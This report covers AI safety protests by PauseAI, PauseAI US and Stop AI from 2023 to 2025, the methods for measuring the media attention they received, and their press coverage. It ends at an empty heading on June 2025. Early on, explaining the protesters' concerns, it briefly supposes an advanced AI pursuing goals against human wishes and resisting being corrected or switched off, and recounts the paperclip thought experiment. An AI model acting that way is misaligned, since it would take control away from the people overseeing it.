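# Media attention to AI safety protests, blockades and hunger strikes, 2023 to 2025

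## Who protested over AI risk between 2023 and 2025, and what did they want?

AI safety protests are demonstrations, blockades and hunger strikes against the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and the governments that allow it. They began in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three groups organised most of them through the end of 2025. PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leadership but make the same demand, and both protest legally. The third group, Stop AI, deliberately breaks the law. It is smaller and based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

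### The worry and the demands

The protesters' main worry is AI risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Several companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, which might help design an even more capable one. Engineers train today's models on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully explain how the models work. If a system that outperformed people pursued a goal that conflicted with what people want, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a powerful AI instructed only to make as many paperclips as possible does so even at the cost of eliminating humanity.

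Stop AI argues in its written proposal that no experiment can establish that an AGI will never want something fatal to humans, and that humans have themselves wiped out many less intelligent species. PauseAI relies more on expert opinion. In a press release for its Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) claimed that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI ends humanity, and asked who would board an aircraft if half the engineers thought the same about a crash. Experts disagree more than this suggests. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind current AI, think extinction possible, while a third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, complained that people were exploiting fear.

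Some protesters also had concerns other than extinction. One London protester told Gordon that demand for her freelance writing had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, though she gave the dangers of future models as her main reason for coming. PauseAI encourages this mixture of concerns. Its stated values include "diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that members may worry about cyberattacks, democracy or extinction, provided they all want a pause.

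The proposed pause concerns frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, which only a few companies build. The idea came from an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI (2024) proposes a longer, binding pause, enforced through an international treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could go beyond GPT-4 only once they could guarantee safety and democratic control. A model would count as beyond GPT-4 if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to exceed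 GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in images, would stay legal. PauseAI accepts that the pause would never end if safety turned out to be unachievable.

Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently, close the companies and divisions that work on general-purpose models, and destroy existing models at or above the level of GPT-4. It would also outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Some of this is careless. The group proposes lowering the limit on training AI systems to 10^12 operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds, and justifies the figure by comparing it with the speed of IBM's Watson. It seems to have confused a total number of operations with a number of operations per second. But the overall demand is easy to grasp as a slogan, which matters more for a group that wants to reach passers-by.

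Under Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in autumn 2025, Stop AI began to talk more about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall reasoned that people who get too scared stop listening.

### The organisations and the split

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger from AI. PauseAI's *About Us* gives the group's first public action as a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which took place on 23 May. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five protesters. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and they wanted governments, above all the EU, to hold a summit on AI risks. The Brussels protest may not have been the first, since an early list on PauseAI's website includes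 one outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and another at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalls that she started as a lone organiser and was able to leave her job because of a small grant and gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 each. PauseAI US is legally and practically independent of the international PauseAI network, whose national chapters in Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere follow a common charter. News stories sometimes conflate the two.

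Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Kirchner had been an electrical technician and a delivery driver, according to Techdirt. In 2022, Reichstadter had fasted for two weeks in Miami over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Both wanted PauseAI to use civil disobedience, but Elmore refused. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI similarly says that the two men set up their own group because its leaders would not allow illegal direct action, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* repeats this explanation.

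Protest groups also disagreed about their aims. In February 2024 PauseAI demonstrated at OpenAI with activists who called themselves No AGI. According to Transformer, Stop AI grew out of that slogan. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported at the time that PauseAI could accept AGI if someone found a safe way to build it, but No AGI could not.

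Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to follow the group's code of conduct. PauseAI forbids violence and verbal aggression, requires protesters to obey all applicable laws, and asks them to report anyone who breaks the rules. Its members are often told that their concerns are crazy, and its stated values include taking extra care not to look crazy. Stop AI also forbids violence and promises to condemn anyone who uses it, but it considers arrest an acceptable consequence of protesting.

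Neither founder of Stop AI was still a member by the end of 2025. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, but Stop AI later said, in a statement Goldman quotes, that it had removed him. If Morgan's date is right, the hunger strike Reichstadter began in September was his own action, not Stop AI's. The group expelled Kirchner in November after he allegedly assaulted Hall and spoke of giving up nonviolence.

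The protests ran on little money. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, two of PauseAI's current leaders, put its total spending at under $600,000 over three years and across more than 15 countries. Goldman calls the Future of Life Institute PauseAI's largest single funder. The similar names cause some confusion, because the $200,000 grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) is for Elmore's organisation, to raise public awareness and build community engagement. Stop AI's finances are unclear.

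### Three ways to protest

A lawful demonstration takes little time and carries little risk for protesters. The one in Brussels was planned to last 75 minutes over lunchtime on a public street, and nobody who went needed to fear the police. It also barely disrupts the company, because staff can walk past the placards and carry on working. Any pressure a demonstration exerts therefore comes almost entirely from the people who see it or hear about it afterwards.

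In a blockade, protesters sit in front of a company's doors or chain them shut. They risk arrest, a criminal record and a trial that may last a year or more. Staff need another way in, and managers must tolerate the obstruction or call the police. Before one such protest at OpenAI, Stop AI announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down at the doors, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*; police arrested three for trespassing. In its proposal, Stop AI responds to worries about convictions by arguing that a criminal record does not matter to the dead.

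In a hunger strike, the protester bears the physical harm and the company faces only a moral demand, though one that becomes harder to ignore as the days pass. Reichstadter sat on a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, while employees came and went as usual. A fast on a public pavement need not break any law or block any door. It also requires very few people, which suits a small movement.

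### The main actions, 2023 to 2025

Most of the dates below come from PauseAI's own records. Reporters counted the protesters in Brussels in 2023 and in London in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for many other events.

| Date | Place | Tactic | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London; OpenAI, San Francisco | Lawful demonstration | Not known |
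| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Lawful demonstration | 5 |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven locations in six countries (organisers' announcement) | Lawful demonstration | Not known |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | Lawful demonstration | Not known |
| February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Lawful demonstration | Not known |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | Lawful demonstration | About 20 in London |
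| February 2025 | Several countries, around the Paris AI summit | Lawful demonstration | Not known |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Blockade | 3 arrested; 6 or more planned to risk arrest (organisers' figure) |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Lawful demonstration | About 75 (organisers' estimate); about 60 by another count |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strike | 3 |

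The seven locations for October 2023 are the planned ones, taken from *Tomorrow, the largest AI Safety protest ever*, which the organisers posted the day before. The table also understates the blockades. Stop AI has said that its members blocked OpenAI's front door several times, and its proposal listed barricades at company entrances among the tactics it was already using in 2024.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, warns that all of the London figures are rough, since people come and go and his numbers usually give the largest crowd present at one moment. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), he writes that before he began organising nearly full-time, about a year earlier, the largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. He also describes attendance as doubling roughly every seven months, up to a march of about 300 in London in February 2026. That last figure overstates the growth, because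 around half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that concentrates on the present harms of AI. When a commenter pointed this out, Miller agreed that nobody should take the seven months literally. The numbers do support the more modest claim that a protest of 75 people in mid-2025 was a record for a movement that had started with five.

### What attention was supposed to achieve

The protesters knew that, with so few people, they depended on others to spread their message. PauseAI's guide for organisers says that even a one-person protest can have a big impact, especially if it gets some media attention. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, protests raise public awareness and support and bring in recruits. Politicians then come to feel responsible for the problem, start negotiating, and eventually sign a treaty. The group adds that even small protests can get very good coverage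 because the subject is fairly new.

Da Rui and Fournes see protests mainly as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and how seriously. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, the movement lacks an organised body of voters. Miller goes further and doubts that persuading more of the public is what PauseAI UK does best, since other organisations spend far more on mass communication and AI's own progress will alarm people anyway. Five protesters and a good photograph may be enough to inform the public, but if protests work by showing politicians how many voters care, publishing that photograph widely could even do harm.

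Stop AI says it protests to make people aware that AI companies are trying to build AGI while admitting that it might cause extinction. It then hopes to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. It takes that threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent campaigns. By Stop AI's own description, the research concerned the overthrow of tyrannical governments, which is a different goal from banning a technology. The group also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate campaign, which it credits with ending new oil and gas licences with the support of far less than 1% of the population. Stop AI also claims that a small group could halt AGI just by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, which would make publicity almost unnecessary.

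Reichstadter sought a narrower audience. His public statement at the start of the fast called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing. He later told Morgan that the aim was "not necessarily about reaching everybody" but finding enough people willing to push back.

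## How can the attention a protest receives be measured?

Reichstadter hoped to reach a few people inside Anthropic, and no public dataset could show whether he did. Attention from the wider public is easier to measure, using dated news stories, Google's figures on searches, and Wikipedia's counts of visits to each article. News stories reflect what editors chose to run, while searches and page views reflect what people looked up themselves. A protest can do well on one and badly on the other, so a claim that it "got attention" means little unless the kind is specified. Finding out what people ended up believing requires a survey.

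### Original reports, reprints and prominence

Most claims about coverage start from a count of articles, which depends on how one treats copies. An original report is a story for which an outlet did its own reporting, for example by sending someone to the protest or interviewing the organisers. Suppose a news agency sends one reporter to a blockade, and 40 local newspapers put the agency's text on their websites. A web search finds 41 articles, but only the agency did any reporting. The number of original reports is the better guide to how newsworthy journalists found the protest, while the total roughly indicates how many readers could have come across it, which also matters to a group trying to spread a message. Separating originals from copies usually means reading the articles, which one person can do in an afternoon if there are a few dozen.

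A simple count also gives a front-page story in a national newspaper the same weight as a paragraph on a trade website. Weighting each story by its outlet's audience can mislead, because audience figures normally cover a whole site over a month. If ten outlets that each have 20 million monthly visitors run a story, a press officer can claim a "reach" of 200 million, although many of those visitors are the same people and most never opened the article. Placement is more informative, including whether a story ran on the front page, how long it stayed on the home page, and how many minutes a broadcaster gave it. The big databases of online news do not record placement, so researchers have to note it at the time or recover it from archived copies.

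The number of views of a video or post is the easiest figure for campaigners to quote. Platforms define views differently, and a view may mean only that a clip began to play as someone scrolled past. Outsiders can also check less than they once could. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can no longer pull rich data from Facebook, X or other social media platforms. That leaves mostly the figures people choose to publish, and few campaigners publicise low view counts.

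### Media Cloud and GDELT

Researchers counting online news on a large scale often use one of two free databases. Media Cloud, run by a nonprofit and two American universities, holds more than 1.8 billion stories. According to Bermejo and colleagues, it adds almost 400,000 a day and has about 26,000 active sources. Users enter search words, a date range and a set of outlets, and get the number of matching stories each day and the percentage of those outlets' stories that matched. Media Cloud provides links to the articles but can't release the articles themselves because of copyright.

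Gaps in Media Cloud's archive make it harder to compare protests between 2023 and 2025. Paywalls and blocks keep some articles out, and Media Cloud has data on an outlet only from the date it began collecting that outlet's feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. The number of stories in the archive has also declined since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that publishers may be blocking automated visitors because of generative AI, or may have stopped producing feeds. A protest in 2025 could therefore show fewer stories than an equally well-covered one in 2023. Measuring coverage as a percentage of all stories in the archive corrects for some of this, but not all of it if the outlets that dropped out wrote more about AI than the rest. Media Cloud also identifies each story by its web address, so the same agency report on 40 newspaper sites can count 40 times.

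The other database is GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone. Its article search works much like Media Cloud's, but covers 65 languages by machine-translating everything into English. It can report matches as a share of all the coverage GDELT monitors or as a raw number (GDELT Project, *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, 2017). A "repeat" filter keeps only articles that use a word at least a chosen number of times, which removes many passing mentions. The search goes back to January 2017 (GDELT Project, *DOC 2.0 Updates*, 2018), well before the first AI safety protests.

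GDELT also has an events database, built by software that tries to extract individual events from the news. It has separate codes for demonstrations, hunger strikes and blockades. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) tested its protest data for six European countries. Human coders checked the stories behind a random sample of 1,000 from almost 380,000 supposed protest events and confirmed only 448. Many of the others had nothing to do with protest, and some were in the wrong place, such as Hong Kong protests labelled as British. The team then trained a classifier to remove errors and kept only events with at least eleven articles, but human coders still confirmed just 58% of what remained. The eleven-article minimum would also be a poor filter for AI safety protests, some of which are very small. One in Brussels drew five people.

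Keyword searches can be run with simpler software, but they return a lot of material that few people would call news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GDELT's article search to collect 921,057 links to articles from six countries that matched AI-related keywords. To remove news aggregators and press-release sites, the researchers kept only domains on a Media Cloud list of news outlets, which left 178,172 links. Their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of those, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, used a similar method for 30 countries and went from 1,218,058 links to 235,636. In both studies about 19% of links passed the news-outlet filter, though it would also have removed any local newspaper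 missing from the list. A raw GDELT total for an AI story may therefore be about five times as large as a count based on a stricter definition of news.

The protest groups' names also make searches unreliable. "Stop AI" and "pause AI" are ordinary English phrases, so a search for either will find unrelated articles, such as ones about teachers who want to stop AI cheating. The only way to detect these false matches is to read a sample of the results. A search for "PauseAI" as one word misses the outlets that write it as two.

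### Google Trends

Search interest is how often people search for a term as a share of all searches, and Google Trends is the usual source for it. Google Trends does not give the number of searches. It takes a sample, works out the term's share of all searches at each point in time, and rescales the results so that the highest point is 100:

index = 100 × (searches for the term ÷ all searches) ÷ (highest such ratio in the window)

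The window is the place and period that the user selects. When the user plots two terms together, Google Trends sets the highest ratio for either term to 100 and scales both terms to it. Adding a second topic therefore changes the numbers for the first, as Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* shows. This can hide a rise in a rare term. The following numbers are invented and based on an assumed total of one billion Google searches each week.

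| Week | Searches for "AI protest" | Searches for "ChatGPT" | Index for "AI protest" on its own | Index for "AI protest" beside "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 2,000 | 9,000,000 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Week of the protest | 4,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.04 |
| After the protest | 2,000 | 9,500,000 | 50 | 0.02 |

Charted alone, the term rises from 50 to 100 and falls back. Charted with "ChatGPT", it appears as a flat line at zero, because 0.04 is too small to see. Both charts are correct, but the first doesn't show that the increase was only 2,000 searches in a billion. Google recommends judging the scale of a trend by comparing it with familiar searches such as types of food, celebrities or the weather.

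Google shows a 0 for any term that very few people search for, so a 0 does not prove that nobody searched. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that isolated spikes in rare terms may be this noise rather than evidence of searches. *Identifying the geographic leading edge of Lyme disease in the United States* used a Google data service that returns missing values when searches fall below an undisclosed threshold. For "tick bite", 30 of the 206 American media markets had no usable data for any year from 2004 to 2021. Given these gaps, a city-level chart for a protest group with a few thousand supporters is unlikely to be much use.

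Because Google samples its search data, the same query can also give different results on different days. *Reliability of Google Trends* found that the correlation between searches and Covid-19 infections in Italy could change substantially depending on the day the data were collected. To reduce this variation, the Lyme disease researchers averaged 30 daily samples. A recent overview of methods, *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, advises researchers to repeat their data extractions and check that the results agree.

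Search interest, as measured by Google Trends, can fall for reasons unrelated to the protest. If a big news event brings millions of extra searches, the protest's share shrinks even though the same number of people looked it up. Trends also misses people who ask a chatbot instead of Google. Google advises treating Trends as one data point among others, not as a poll.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia avoids the scaling problem because it publishes absolute numbers. Anyone can look up how many times a given article was loaded on any day since July 2015. A rise from 200 to 400 views means 200 more page loads, whatever happened to other articles, but not necessarily 200 more readers, because repeat visits count too. Visits through an alternative title (a redirect) count towards that title and not the main article, unless the person looking up the figures asks for both. Wikimedia, which runs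 the site, does not release the location of an article's readers or the page that sent them there, so nobody can check whether they came from a news story about a protest.

Wikipedia's traffic also includes visits by software. Wikimedia separates people from search-engine crawlers and other automated programs, but some bots pass as people. According to NDTV's *Wikipedia claims human page views down because bots are stealing data*, Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic around May 2025, updated its bot detection and reclassified its data for March to August. It found that bots built to evade detection had caused much of the rise in May and June. Studies of the Google DeepMind protest of 30 June 2025 should therefore use the corrected figures. Comparing mobile and desktop visits is a quick way to identify likely bot traffic. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) excluded pages where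 mobile visits made up less than 5% or more than 95% of the total.

Human visits to Wikipedia have also been falling, by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to a Wikimedia finding cited by Seets and colleagues. Wikimedia attributes the decline to generative AI and AI summaries in search results. An article about AI risk whose views held steady over that year did slightly better than Wikipedia as a whole.

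### Excess attention

All these measures need a comparison with normal conditions. The baseline is the level of coverage or searching one would expect had the protest not happened, and excess attention is whatever comes on top of it. To calculate it, subtract the baseline from each day's value and add up the results:

excess attention = sum over all days of (observed value − baseline)

Suppose a set of outlets normally publishes 21 articles a week about AI risk, and publishes 24 in the week of a protest. The excess is 3, but the number would vary from week to week even without a protest. The simplest model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average, or about 4.6 articles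 here. Under this model, 24 or more articles would appear in about 28% of weeks by chance, so an excess of 3 cannot be distinguished from normal variation.

A result is commonly said to stand out when it is about two standard deviations above the average. Here that means about 9 extra articles, for a total of 30. Chance alone would produce 30 or more articles in only about 4% of weeks. The protest may still have caused the 3 extra articles in the first case, and reading the articles could show this even though the total cannot.

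How easy a rise is to detect depends on how broad the search is. In this table, which also uses invented baselines, a narrower search needs far fewer articles:

| What the search looks for | Normal weekly articles | Standard deviation | Weekly total that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protest group's name | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3 |
| AI risk | 21 | 4.6 | 30 |
| AI in general | 7,000 | 84 | about 7,160 |

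Three articles are an unusual amount of coverage for a little-known group, but too few to cause a detectable rise in articles about AI risk, let alone all articles about AI. A protest can therefore make a group much better known without measurably affecting coverage of the issue.

News coverage varies more than the Poisson distribution assumes, because journalists follow one another and one event can set off many stories. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, the example would need about 18 extra articles instead of 9. The baseline is also an estimate, and if it comes from only four earlier weeks, the threshold rises from 9 to about 10 even under the Poisson model. The baseline may also need to account for regular patterns, since Wikipedia views drop at weekends and views of the singer Mariah Carey's page jump every December. Anyone who tests twelve protests against the 4% standard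 has a better than one-in-three chance of finding at least one "success" by luck.

A total also doesn't show how long the attention lasted. Thirty extra articles on one day give the same total as one extra article a day for a month. *Attention and counter-framing in the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter* observes that attention which builds rapidly can also fade rapidly, while presenting an issue in a suitable way can sustain moderate interest for longer. The highest daily count and the number of days above the baseline are therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

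### Other news in the same week

Even a large rise in attention may have a cause other than the protest. This problem, called confounding, is especially common with protests because organisers choose dates when people are already paying attention. *Quantifying Public Interest in Police Reforms by Mining Internet Search Data*, a study of another movement, covered the 41 days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Americans made about 1.35 million searches for police "reform" or "reforms", 3,668% more than expected. But those weeks also included the killing itself, the charges against the officer, and testimony to Congress by Floyd's brother. Searches began to rise on 25 May, the day of the killing and a day before the local protests started. The study measured the excess for the whole sequence of events, and the protests' share is much harder to establish.

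PauseAI protested around the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025. A summit gives editors a reason to run a story at that moment, which improves the chance of coverage but makes the protest's effect harder to isolate. If articles about AI risk rose from 21 to 60 in a summit week, and 6 of the 60 mentioned the protest, it would be unreasonable to credit the protest with all 39 extra articles. Even some of the 6 might have appeared without it. It would help to compare the week with another summit that had no protest, and to check whether the rise began before the protest did.

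Other news at the same time can also make a protest look less newsworthy than it was. The political activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah on 10 September 2025, the same month as the hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Seets and colleagues, Kirk's Wikipedia article had nearly 15 million views that day, compared with 5.2 million in total before then. Reporters and readers had less time for other subjects, so weak coverage of a hunger strike that week would be poor evidence that editors found it dull.

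### The protest and its cause

A report of a blockade can cover the arrests without mentioning why people protested, and an article on extinction from AI can leave out the protests about it. Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish selection bias, which comes from outlets' decisions about which events to cover, from description bias, which comes from how they portray those events. Article counts provide some information about selection but almost none about description.

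To measure attention to both the protest and its cause, someone has to read each story and record whether it gives the protesters' reasons, quotes one of them, and mentions extinction. Suppose ten outlets cover a blockade and two of them explain the concern about AI. The second number matters more to PauseAI, which wants protests to raise public awareness of the danger. A group that wants recruits might reasonably care about the first, since people can look up its reasons once they know its name. Searches for "Stop AI" can also rise without any rise in searches for "AI extinction".

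### Checking a claim that a protest "got attention"

- What did the person count: original reports, every web page with a matching phrase, or views?
- Did anyone read the matches to remove reprints and unrelated uses of the group's name?
- What was the normal level beforehand, and how many weeks went into that estimate?
- Is the rise bigger than chance would produce? With a normal count of N, look for at least 2 × √N extra.
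- If the evidence is a Google Trends chart, does the rise appear again when someone repeats the query on another day?
- What else happened that week that could have raised or lowered the numbers?
- How many of the stories explain why people were protesting?
- Is this one of many protests, picked because it did best?

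## What coverage did PauseAI's lawful demonstrations receive?

Most of PauseAI's demonstrations between 2023 and 2025 received either a story in a local newspaper or no recorded coverage. Politico, TIME, Wired or Bloomberg covered a few, but not the largest ones.

Most of the record comes from PauseAI's own press page, which lists its coverage and, for some stories, the protest they were about. Several outlets, including Euronews and Business Insider, are listed without an event. A campaign group has good reason to list all the coverage it can find, so if the page has no story about a protest, the organisers probably knew of none. This is weaker evidence that a protest got no coverage in countries where PauseAI had few people to read the local press.

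### Brussels and London, May 2023

PauseAI's press page lists two local papers, the Islington Tribune and the Camden New Journal, as having covered the protest at Google DeepMind's London office that began on 19 May. Two years later, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser wrote that the Tribune had first reported on the movement when Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller protested in the streets around King's Cross. This was probably the Google DeepMind protest, which would mean that a protest by two people received local coverage.

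The Brussels protest of 23 May received fuller coverage. Volpicelli wrote a whole article for Politico about five people standing outside Microsoft's lobbying office, including the founder's biography, the group's demands and a reply from Microsoft. The article called the demonstration "puny" but explained in detail why the protesters were there, and it described a placard about a 10% risk of extinction. Two visits that week gave editors a reason to run the story: Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Brussels to meet legislators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was touring European capitals. PauseAI's other protests that week, at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got one sentence between them.

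### The protest at Sam Altman's talk

On 24 May, the day after Brussels, Altman spoke at University College London (UCL). In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, Kahn (2023) described half a dozen young men holding signs outside, beside a queue for a 985-seat auditorium. One of them had a megaphone and accused Altman of having a Messiah complex. Vincent (2023), in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, described "a handful of protesters" and a queue hundreds deep.

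Both reporters had come for Altman, who had testified to the US Senate the week before and had since met the leaders of France, Poland and Spain. Kahn's headline for Fortune was about Elon Musk and Mars. The second half of Vincent's headline for The Verge was about the protesters, but most of the article covered what Altman said on stage. Even so, the protesters got far more space than six people normally would. Seven of the 16 paragraphs in Kahn's article and five of the 15 in Vincent's deal at least partly with them or their demands. Both articles open with the protest and return to it at the end.

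The coverage also explained the protesters' reasons. Stewart, by then a master's student at UCL who had helped organise the protest, spoke to both reporters. Kahn reported that Stewart cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly grave harm from advanced AI. Vincent quoted an Oxford student, Gideon Futerman, who argued that someone should probably stop OpenAI whether or not Altman was exaggerating what it could build. Vincent's article reported the protesters' warning that AI could harm humanity but did not use the word "extinction".

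PauseAI gained little attention. Stewart told Kahn that his group shared many of PauseAI's goals but was not affiliated with it, and Kahn mentioned PauseAI only for its picket at Google DeepMind. Vincent's story in The Verge did not mention PauseAI at all. A later version of PauseAI's press page nevertheless lists both articles.

Fortune and The Verge would almost certainly have covered Altman's visit without a protest, so the protesters probably generated no extra articles. But their criticism appeared in that coverage, where people reading about Altman saw it. Stewart told Vincent that Altman came out afterwards and talked to the protesters for about a minute about OpenAI's approach to safety, which left Stewart "slightly more worried".

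### Harrison's comparison with genetically modified crops

Charlie Harrison, who worked on a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance in 2023, used the UCL protest to argue that small AI protests could attract outsized coverage. For the project, he studied the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops to assess whether protests could bring about a US-led AI pause within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and surveyed six historians of the subject.

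Harrison found no case in the late 1990s of tens of thousands of people marching against GM crops. Small groups still won significant media attention, for example by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, or by protesting naked at the World Food Summit. Press coverage of GM crops meanwhile grew and became more hostile, and opposition in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999. By 1999 the European Union had in effect stopped approving new GM crops. Harrison concluded that a protest movement can affect public opinion without large crowds, and that AI protests might draw journalists' attention to the risk of extinction, a theme in only about 5% of news articles on AI up to 2020.

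It is hard to say how much of the GM coverage was due to the superheroes. The rise in coverage coincided with mad cow disease, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the first shipments of GM crops to Europe, which Harrison considers crucial. The campaign also had the support of large environmental organisations and of Green politicians in several governments. People remember stunts that got into the papers and forget the ones that didn't, so a history of famous protests will tend to make small protests look effective. By Harrison's own account, more coverage was also not enough, and the tone of GM stories mattered more than their number.

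The AI side of the comparison rests on one named case, the UCL protest. Harrison lists the BBC, TIME, The Verge and Fortune among the outlets that covered it, and says the timing was key because the media wanted to write about AI policy anyway. That is correct, but it weakens the conclusion. If editors wanted the story because of Altman, the protest shows how a few people can get into a big story, but it is little evidence that they can create one. Harrison, who discloses having been at the protest, adds that small protests are not always effective.

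A fairer test would count every protest. PauseAI's list has 14 entries for 2023, two of them marked as not officially its own. Its press page links specific stories to only four: Google DeepMind, Brussels, UCL and Bletchley Park. The other ten include demonstrations in Melbourne, at the United Nations in New York, and in Parliament Square in London. Some may have received coverage that the page does not include or does not link to an event, and Wired did publish a profile of the movement. But most small protests in 2023 seem to have received little or no coverage. Harrison was right that a tiny protest can appear in major outlets, though Brussels is a better example than UCL because the protesters were the subject of the coverage there.

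### From October 2023 to the Paris summit

Seven protests were planned in six countries for 21 October 2023, but PauseAI's press page lists no coverage of them. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group that promoted the protests, named no press coverage in its newsletter either, and sent supporters to its own LinkedIn page for highlights and speeches. The group also mentioned an exposé of the campaign by a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt. It accused Weiss-Blatt of cherry-picking screenshots but was glad that more people now knew about the group.

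On 1 November, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park outside the first international summit on AI safety. PauseAI's page lists a story in the Islington Tribune and a video interview by the outlet Peeps. A similar kind of event had helped the protesters at UCL get coverage, but this time the only newspaper to run a story specifically about the protest seems to have been a local one. The list could easily omit brief mentions in longer reports on the summit.

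PauseAI's most widely reported demonstration before 2026 took place at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024, jointly with No AGI. The Decoder reported that dozens of people came. PauseAI's press page also lists stories in Bloomberg, VentureBeat, NHK World Japan, Futurism, ReadWrite, NewsBytes and BNN, for a total of eight outlets. The protest was the main subject of these stories, but it isn't clear how many of the outlets sent anyone. The Decoder used a picture of a different PauseAI demonstration and said so in the caption, which suggests it was working from other outlets' reports. The eight stories may therefore be based on only two or three original reports.

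OpenAI had recently dropped a ban on military uses of its AI from its terms of service and was reportedly working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity. The protesters objected to this, although The Decoder described the development of AGI as their main concern. Of the six headlines PauseAI lists for the protest, however, four mention the military or the Pentagon, two mention AGI and none mentions extinction. The military angle probably made the protest easier to report but drew attention away from the message PauseAI most wanted to spread. Some headlines also exaggerated, describing protesters who "swarm" or "surround" the office.

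On 13 May 2024, a week before Seoul hosted the second AI summit, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries. Gordon attended the London protest for TIME, along with about 20 protesters, took the photographs, and wrote a story entirely about the protest, the reasons for it and the disagreement among experts. Wired also sent a reporter, probably to London as well, since its article lists San Francisco, New York, Berlin, Rome and Ottawa as places where other protests were going on. The article's main point was that the group had not yet worked out how to communicate its message. Slashdot, a technology news discussion site, reproduced the opening under the title *How Do You Protest AI Development?* In it, the mostly young, male crowd chants for safe AI, hesitates over when it wants it, and switches to a chant about a pause. The excerpt drew about 170 comments and brought the story to some people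 who would not have opened Wired.

Protests in thirteen countries led to two known original reports, both apparently from the same spot in Westminster. Protesting in many cities allowed PauseAI to call the action global, which both articles mentioned, but it does not seem to have increased coverage.

PauseAI describes the protests around the Paris summit in February 2025 as larger than those of May 2024, with Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo taking part for the first time. But its press page lists only one story about them, in Westminster Extra, a free local paper in London.

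### Google DeepMind, June 2025

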